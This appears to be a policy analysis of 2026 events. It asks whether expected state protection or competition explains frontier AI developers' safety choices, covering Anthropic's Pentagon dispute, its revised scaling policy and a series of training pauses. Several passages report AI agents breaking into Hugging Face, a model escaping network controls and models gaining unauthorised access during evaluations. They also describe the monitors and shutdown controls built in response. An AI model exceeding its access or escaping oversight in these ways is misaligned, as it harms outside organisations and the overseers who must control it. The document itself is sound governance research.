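The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that it did not apply to a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms. She also concluded that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

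The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product's design or operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's use of it by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if Anthropic's intentions are good. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

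On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the majority had read a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor. On 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). There is no known public report of a decision by early December.

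Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, companies that want defence work will have a reason to train theirs to refuse fewer. That could make them less careful about military uses, but it would not be moral hazard, because nobody would expect the state to pay for an accident.

### What Anthropic had lost by December

The department was slow to stop using Claude. CNBC reported that the department used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The 180 days ran out around the start of September, but on 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still unfinished. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only war work, supply-chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses.

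Unlike the Pentagon, civilian agencies sought to work with Anthropic. In October the Department of Health and Human Services gave notice that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. The needs it listed were ordinary chatbot tasks such as drafting and summarising. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought the notice looked like an admission that the department had become dependent on Claude.

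A government that depends on a developer is more likely to rescue it, so this is a small sign of Trout's second condition, that officials must see the industry as worth rescuing. But David Timm, a contracts lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, pointed out that the health department had already managed without Claude during Trump's ban. The new contract was also meant to last only six months.

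Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that on 27 October the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the government's expected saving at $1 billion and says that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. A 40% discount that saves $1 billion implies sales of about $1.5 billion after the discount, more than seven times the $200 million ceiling on the 2025 defence contract. However, the savings figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and no agency has to buy anything.

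The break with the Pentagon was partial, and the courts undid some of it within six months. It also differed in kind from the German reform, which removed the savings banks' explicit legal guarantee. Anthropic lost a customer, some goodwill and, at most, a private hope that officials would treat it gently after an accident.

The break could have lengthened or shortened Anthropic's testing, because losing hope of state help with accident losses is a reason to test longer, while losing future profits is a reason to test less. Suppose Anthropic had expected the state to absorb a tenth of a $50 billion accident loss, and stopped expecting it. An accident would then cost it $5 billion more. If the break also reduced its future profits by $5 billion, it would have that much less to lose by failing. In the testing model the two changes cancel out, and a developer with an initial charter value of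 $10 billion tests for 8.5 weeks before and after. Anthropic claims that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that is its own figure, and lost sales are larger than lost profit.

### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to wait. But a clause from October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones.

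Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, three days before Hegseth's post. It replaces the general promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
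|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety | Yes, until it can |
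| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind and can't show that its model is safe | To explain its decision in a public report | No |

The first three rows are scenarios from the policy's appendix on competitors. The last row covers what they leave out, and it is the situation a frontier developer is most likely to be in. For a less capable model that could still help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards or better ones, but it makes no general promise to wait if they prove inadequate.

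Uncertainty also has a different effect here than in OpenAI's rival-release clause. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor's system is dangerous before it can lower its safeguards, so a lack of information keeps them in place. Anthropic must pause only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its rivals' caution, so without that evidence it can go ahead.

In the testing model, a lead over rivals lowers v, the loss from a week's delay. Anthropic has therefore committed to wait alone mainly when it would lose little by waiting. This commitment is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything in OpenAI's 2025 revision, although Anthropic's argument concerns danger to the world rather than lost customers.

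#### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal model that adds significant risk. In each report, Anthropic must describe how each kind of catastrophe could happen, what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

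If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that can choose directors. Under OpenAI's framework, the board can overrule the chief executive but doesn't have to approve his decisions in advance.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their comments are public. In February Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, but it was running trials.

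Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for misconduct by employees or AI models. Another is to get better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic says these are goals rather than hard commitments, and that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

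The revision fits competitive pressure better than moral hazard. Anthropic gave up a duty to pause that could have slowed it relative to rivals, and took on reporting duties that require staff effort but need not delay a release. A developer that expected the state to absorb its losses would have reason to cut back on both kinds of duty. This is only modest evidence, because reports are a much smaller burden than a pause of several months, and a company that had lost interest in safety might publish them to look responsible.

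#### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. On biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not show that they were safe, but the results were not enough to show that they were dangerous either. Second, the US federal government had turned against regulation, so no law was likely to hold competitors to the same standard. Third, one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

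The policy argues more generally that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Like the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause, this argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents.

The employee who led the rewrite gave a blunter reason on the day it was released. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The old promise could soon have required such a pause, which he thought would be a mistake unless other developers joined in.

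GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accepts part of this in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, and values the new reports for their openness. But it objects that the reports rely largely on Anthropic's word, and worries that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The second worry matters for detecting moral hazard, because a rival that followed Anthropic's example would look as if it had become careless on its own.

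Anthropic's announcement referred to Washington to describe a government that would not restrain its competitors, rather than to suggest that it expected state protection. Without that restraint, Anthropic would lose more by waiting, but this doesn't reduce what it would lose in an accident.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Judging by the numbering, Anthropic amended Version 3.0 four times in nineteen weeks. Both versions still have an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

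### Whether the dispute could have caused the revision

Moral hazard predicts that a developer will take more care once it loses protection. The revision would be evidence against this only if Anthropic wrote version 3.0 in response to the loss. But Anthropic published the policy three days before the announcements of 27 February and seven days before the formal determination. It released a Roadmap and a first Risk Report on its models at the same time, and preparing all three documents would have taken more than a few days.

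The strongest evidence comes from the same employee, who said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. That means he began around February 2025, five months before Anthropic won the defence contract. This was also just after Trump's inauguration, but he had joined the company full-time that January to work on the policy, which is a simpler explanation of the date. He also wrote that poor prospects for regulation were not new and had not prompted the revision, which he described mainly as a correction of design flaws.

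His account is self-interested, since a company accused of abandoning a promise would like the decision to look considered, and no dated draft is public. The talks with the Pentagon were under way before 24 February, and Anthropic may have changed the wording or the release date because of them. But given the dates, Anthropic almost certainly did not begin rewriting its framework because it had lost the government's favour. The revision is therefore not evidence about how a developer behaves after losing protection.

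The episode gives another reason to keep rules on military use separate from safety precautions. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and expanded its safety framework on the same day. A year later Anthropic kept its limits on weapons and surveillance, lost a government customer as a result, and loosened its commitment to pause in the same week.

### Anthropic and OpenAI from March to June 2026

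A better test would look at what Anthropic did after the break and compare it with OpenAI, which kept the government's favour. The dated evidence for the four months is thin:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with Washington | Lost the Pentagon's business in March; came under export restrictions in June | Held its new defence agreement throughout |
| Published rules | Amended its framework on 2 April | Kept its 2025 framework; in May added a separate one for regulators |
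| Outside testing | No dated access period known | SecureBio tested two earlier versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April; METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on 26 June |
| Regular risk assessments | First Risk Report in February, with the next due between late May and late August | No fixed schedule; a promise to publish results for each major release |

Testing time, the obvious measure, can't be compared before and after the break because the dated access periods for Anthropic's models end with Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier. The published rules don't distinguish the companies much either, since Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with AI laws. The Risk Reports do distinguish Anthropic, but it committed to them before it lost anything.

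In the most visible event of the period, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June and restored them on 1 July (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The shutdown was the Commerce Department's decision, so those weeks were not a voluntary pause. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the episode as a dispute that lasted several weeks. It was Anthropic's second clash with the government in four months, so even if the company's conduct had clearly changed by the summer, either clash could have been the cause.

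### Why two companies are not enough

Suppose researchers had one access period for each company before the break and one after. The two companies' access periods in 2025 had a standard deviation of about eight days. If each of the four figures varies independently by that much, the difference-in-differences estimate has a standard deviation of 8 × √4, or 16 days. An effect would then have to exceed about 31 days to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than the longest access period either company gave in 2025, 28 days.

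Data on more models would help with this problem but would not fix a worse one, which is that the estimate includes the effect of anything else that happened to only one company that spring. If Anthropic tested for five days longer because its new models were better at hacking, the method would attribute all five days to the quarrel, however many models it had data on. The German study could average out such coincidences because it covered more than a thousand banks.

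A comparison of two companies can prove little about whether government favour affects care. Even if it had no effect, the company that lost favour would show the larger increase in care half the time by chance. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, researchers would need to compare it with 19 similar companies that kept the government's favour, but only 12 companies in the world published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

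The comparison also assumes that the two companies were on parallel paths beforehand, and they weren't. In spring 2025 OpenAI loosened many of its procedures while Anthropic activated stronger safeguards. Extending the period past June would introduce other causes. By the end of November, after several rivals had disclosed models acting beyond their instructions, Anthropic was adding six weeks of safety work to each new model (Dima, 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*).

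The break also affected OpenAI, which signed an agreement for classified work just as the Pentagon was expelling a competitor. If that made OpenAI more confident of the government's support, it may have become less careful, which would widen the gap between the companies even if Anthropic changed nothing. OpenAI might equally have become more cautious because it now had a valuable customer to lose, or have sped up its releases to win over Anthropic's other customers while they were nervous.

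## The pauses and stricter rules of July to November 2026

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between then and the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their most capable models, even though President Trump was dismissing calls to regulate the industry. These pauses are the strongest evidence against a simple moral-hazard account, since the two companies would have had little reason to pause if state protection had made them indifferent to accidents. But most of the pauses followed accidents, which can make a company more careful whatever it expects from the government.

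### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the other workloads one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

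On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

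The April 2025 framework had loosened many of OpenAI's procedures but set stricter requirements for models that proved dangerous. Those requirements took the company time to meet in August 2026. OpenAI says it followed them, and it decided for itself when it had done enough. As part of its evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

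On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

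| Company | What it stopped or held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with workloads resuming one at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
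| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations with outside parties and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, according to its post of 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after the incident of 20 September |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, and still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

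Adding up these periods would be misleading, because some overlapped and each covered different work.

### What the pauses cost

In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

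OpenAI now requires software to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models in the monitored activity.

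Constantin overstates that by describing it as a fifth of the machine, because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work took up 30% of OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total. Still, on a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead would mean doing about 17% less of the monitored work. The expense also continues after the pauses end, and a company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something cheaper.

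### The framework rewrite

OpenAI also said in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in but also a response to its models reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. There is no known public report of a new version by early December 2026.

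In the meantime, OpenAI described its new practices in the post of 18 November. It trains frontier models without live access to the internet and uses teams of its own strongest models to look for ways out. It monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ITHome adds that a central control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

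A researcher who compared only the published versions of OpenAI's framework would find no change after April 2025 and miss the largest tightening in the company's public record. In 2026 practice seems to have become safer while the official rules did not change, though most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI. The delay in rewriting the rules is also a problem, because a company can abandon a practice described in a blog post more easily than a rule in its framework.

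### Anthropic's delays

In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few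 months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody outside can check the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which told investors that it had put off training a new base model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The blogger accepts that there was a real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

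He also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on schedule, ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress in September, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The November delay is therefore limited evidence of care, because Anthropic pushed back the start of a future product but kept selling new ones, and customers would not notice the delay for months.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026, may be a better case. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing this. The delay began before the July accidents, so they can't explain it. But Anthropic lost the Pentagon's favour at the end of February, so its expectations of the government may have changed at about the time the delay began.

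### Google and Meta

Google moved faster, and its DeepMind laboratory released four versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn. On 30 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become the laboratory's head in August. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that he said "being at the frontier is priority zero". He credited part of the progress to AI systems that help build their successors, the kind of work Amodei wanted to slow down, and said Google would keep people in charge of it because of the danger of losing control.

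Google stood to gain a lot commercially from an early release. It had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and in August the analysts at SemiAnalysis more or less dismissed Gemini, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. In October Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day because investors feared its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed out Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

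All four companies faced the same president, so his policies alone can't explain why they behaved differently. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed break-ins by their models in July, paused training. Google, which was trying to catch up, did not announce a comparable pause in the interview. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, but accidents and market position explain these differences better than federal protection does.

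### Was expected protection rising or falling?

By mid-September Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. A developer could take that as a promise of few new federal rules, though it was not a promise to pay for an accident or to stop victims from suing.

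On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. This is similar to an insurer recommending precautions but covering customers whether or not they take them.

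The accord may still have had some effect. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it called "deep access" to its models and systems, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. Altman had already backed independent evaluators in September, before the signing, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in concluding that political pressure had forced the company to act. The access may also be narrower than it sounds. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

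Other parts of the government were less friendly. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters, which reported it in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. An inquiry can end without a penalty, but it makes it harder for developers to count on lenient enforcement. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms made further investigations more likely.

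Developers therefore probably expected less protection during the autumn, at least from lenient enforcement and liability. The president's hostility to new rules had changed little, and there was no clear news about a rescue. The 11-day halt in September and Anthropic's delay in November are thus compatible with moral hazard.

The pauses of July and August are harder to reconcile with a simple moral-hazard account, because OpenAI began them before the senator's inquiry, the confirmation of the federal investigation and the midterm elections. They followed an accident, and no comparable sign of lost protection came before them.

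### Why the companies slowed down

#### Fear of their own losses

A model that escapes its controls can harm the company that built it. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Anthropic delayed its training partly to stop thieves from copying its most valuable property. Even a developer that victims could not sue would want to prevent such damage and theft, so these precautions are weak evidence of what either company expected from the state.

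Precautions that mainly protect strangers are more informative. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and warned other customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also gave up sales of GPT-6.1 Astra for at least several weeks. A company that expected others to bear all the losses from cyberattacks would have had less reason to annoy its customers.

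A costly pause can also put a rough limit on how much state protection a company expects. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-week pause costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, preventing an expected loss of $500 million. A developer that cares only about its share of that loss will pause if it expects the state to absorb no more than 60% of it. If an accident would also destroy $25 billion of the developer's future profits, the pause saves a further $250 million, and the developer will pause even if it expects the state to absorb the whole accident loss. A company that paused therefore can't have expected the state to protect it from everything, including lost business, but it may still have expected a good deal of help.

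#### Lawsuits

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. At least eight other states were already suing it over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

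California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it falls outside Trump's order against state AI laws, as do the suits against xAI.

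California's suit came too late to cause the summer pauses, as did the state's subpoena, which arrived in October. OpenAI's lawyers could still have foreseen legal trouble in July. The company published its list of safeguards two days after California filed. That was too little time to build the safeguards, but the suit could have influenced when OpenAI described them.

#### Share offerings and staff

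A company that plans to sell shares has reasons to avoid a disaster just before the sale and to tell investors about any delay that might reduce its revenue. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus as a risk to revenue, then presented it as a safety measure eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day, but this is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. They had been able to read about it since October, and MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy.

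The prospect of a listing seems to have had a different effect at OpenAI. Constantin reports that in July the company dissolved the preparedness team responsible for its framework and described this as streamlining before a possible share sale. A planned listing can therefore encourage a company to cut safety staff as well as to protect its reputation.

Staff can press for caution because the companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. He claims that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the same practice. If he is right, a developer loses people when it looks careless, and no government can compensate it for that. But he was explaining why his own strategy works, and he gave no figures. Zvi worries that candidates might praise a practice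 mainly to show they would fit in.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman publicly agreed. On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would require government-approved testing and stop developers from training or releasing models past certain levels of ability without better safeguards. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, which society could relax as safeguards improve. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to set such limits, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

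Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that they wanted shared standards so that progress would not put the more cautious companies at a disadvantage. In the testing model, an agreement on such standards lowers v, the loss from a week's delay, because a company that waits no longer loses customers to one that doesn't.

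Anthropic's own proposals suggest how much this might matter. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Competition explains why Anthropic will wait only two weeks alone. Expected protection does not, because the company would have the same claim on the state's help in either case. With k at 0.2, the testing model would produce the same gap if a week's delay harmed Anthropic roughly four to nine times as much when it waited alone as when everyone waited. However, a proposal to Congress is an opening bid, and Anthropic may have asked for more than it expects or wants.

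Amodei also asked Congress not to weaken victims' right to sue, and argued that obeying an AI law should not protect a developer from liability. He opposed a federal law that would broadly override state rules. A company that counted on relief from liability would be unlikely to campaign against it. His is probably the clearest statement by any head of a frontier developer that he does not want one of the main forms of government protection. But he risked little by saying so, since Congress showed no sign of granting such relief, and the position fits the reputation Anthropic promotes.

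Calls for joint slowing can also serve the companies that make them. A leading company benefits if the law keeps its rivals from catching up, and large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones. Google's sudden recovery in the autumn gave OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to favour a slower race, though both had called for one before most of the new Gemini models came out. Both also kept releasing models while they called for restraint, as the Washington Post noted in a report that ANI summarised. An insincere company would do that, but so would one that wanted to slow down and, under competitive pressure, was unwilling to do so alone.

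### How careful OpenAI had been before July

Even if the new rules show that OpenAI takes safety seriously, they don't show that it was reasonably careful before. In its August post, OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

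The company later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, it already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own research. Applying it would have taken computing power and engineers' time, so haste could explain the omission, as could a belief that others would bear the harm from an accident. Pachocki's explanation, an honest mistake about the danger, fits the facts equally well.

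One accident also does not prove carelessness, since a careful company can be unlucky. The complaint cites more than 80 incidents, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they were cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks. The count also depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and how hard it looked for incidents afterwards. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

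The testing model shows why the tightening can't settle the question. Suppose an accident convinces a developer that the danger is twice as great as it thought, so that it raises its estimate of p, the chance of a disaster without testing, from 2.5% to 5%. The other numbers are the same as in the starting case:

| What the developer expects | Weeks of testing before the accident | Weeks of testing afterwards | Increase in weeks |
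|---|---|---|---|
| To bear the whole loss | 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| The state to absorb half the loss | 1.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

If both developers were already doing some testing, they add the same number of weeks after the accident. The increase, before rounding, is (1/k)·ln(new p/old p), which does not contain s, the state's share of the loss. The protected developer roughly quadruples its testing, which would look impressive if announced, but it still tests only as long as the unprotected developer did before the accident.

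## Why competition leaves the same evidence, and what could separate the two

A developer that counts on the state and a developer that fears a rival can cut the same precautions on the same day. The German savings banks offered a dated change in protection and a large control group. None of the AI cases offers both:

| Case | Change in protection | Change in conduct | Rival events | Control group | Best explanation |
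|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German savings banks, 2001 | A settlement began to phase out their state guarantee | Safer borrowers and smaller loans | None comparable, but a recession in 2002–03 | 877 other German banks | Moral hazard |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2024–25 | No obvious change before the sharpest cut, in May 2024 | A week or less for some tests | xAI and Anthropic released models just before GPT-4.5 | None with enough dated figures | Competition |
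| Google's late model card, March 2025 | The new president had dropped his predecessor's approach to AI safety | Google published the card 22 days after release | Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the month before | None | Either |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | End of a federal reporting duty; public backing for Stargate | Looser procedures, a rival-release clause and some stricter duties | Four rival models in about nine weeks | Google and Anthropic, for the clause only | Competition for the clause; unclear for the rest |
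| Defence contracts, July 2025 | Contracts worth up to $200 million each | Mostly stricter at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Grok 4 and GPT-5, both within four weeks | Almost none | More capable models and European rules |
| xAI, 2024–26 | Alliance, quarrel and reconciliation with the president | Weak throughout, slightly better in August 2025 | xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals | xAI at other times | Long-standing weakness, which competition made worse |
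| Anthropic's framework, February 2026 | Loss of the Pentagon's business, days after the revision | No general promise to pause, but new public reports | Close rivals, with no federal rules to restrain them | OpenAI alone | Competition |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, July–November 2026 | Little change before the summer pauses; more scrutiny later | Paused training and delayed releases | Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in the autumn | Google and Meta, in different market positions | Accidents |

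Competition explains most of the looser conduct in the AI cases, but it will often look like the best explanation whether or not it is. Rival launches are so frequent that almost any decision falls near one, while clear changes in protection are rare.

### Obstacles to separating the two

#### Rivalry with China

A government that worries about falling behind China has a reason to support its own developers, and the same worry gives the developers a reason to hurry. News about Chinese AI can therefore raise both s, the share of a loss that a developer expects the state to absorb, and v, the cost of a week's delay.

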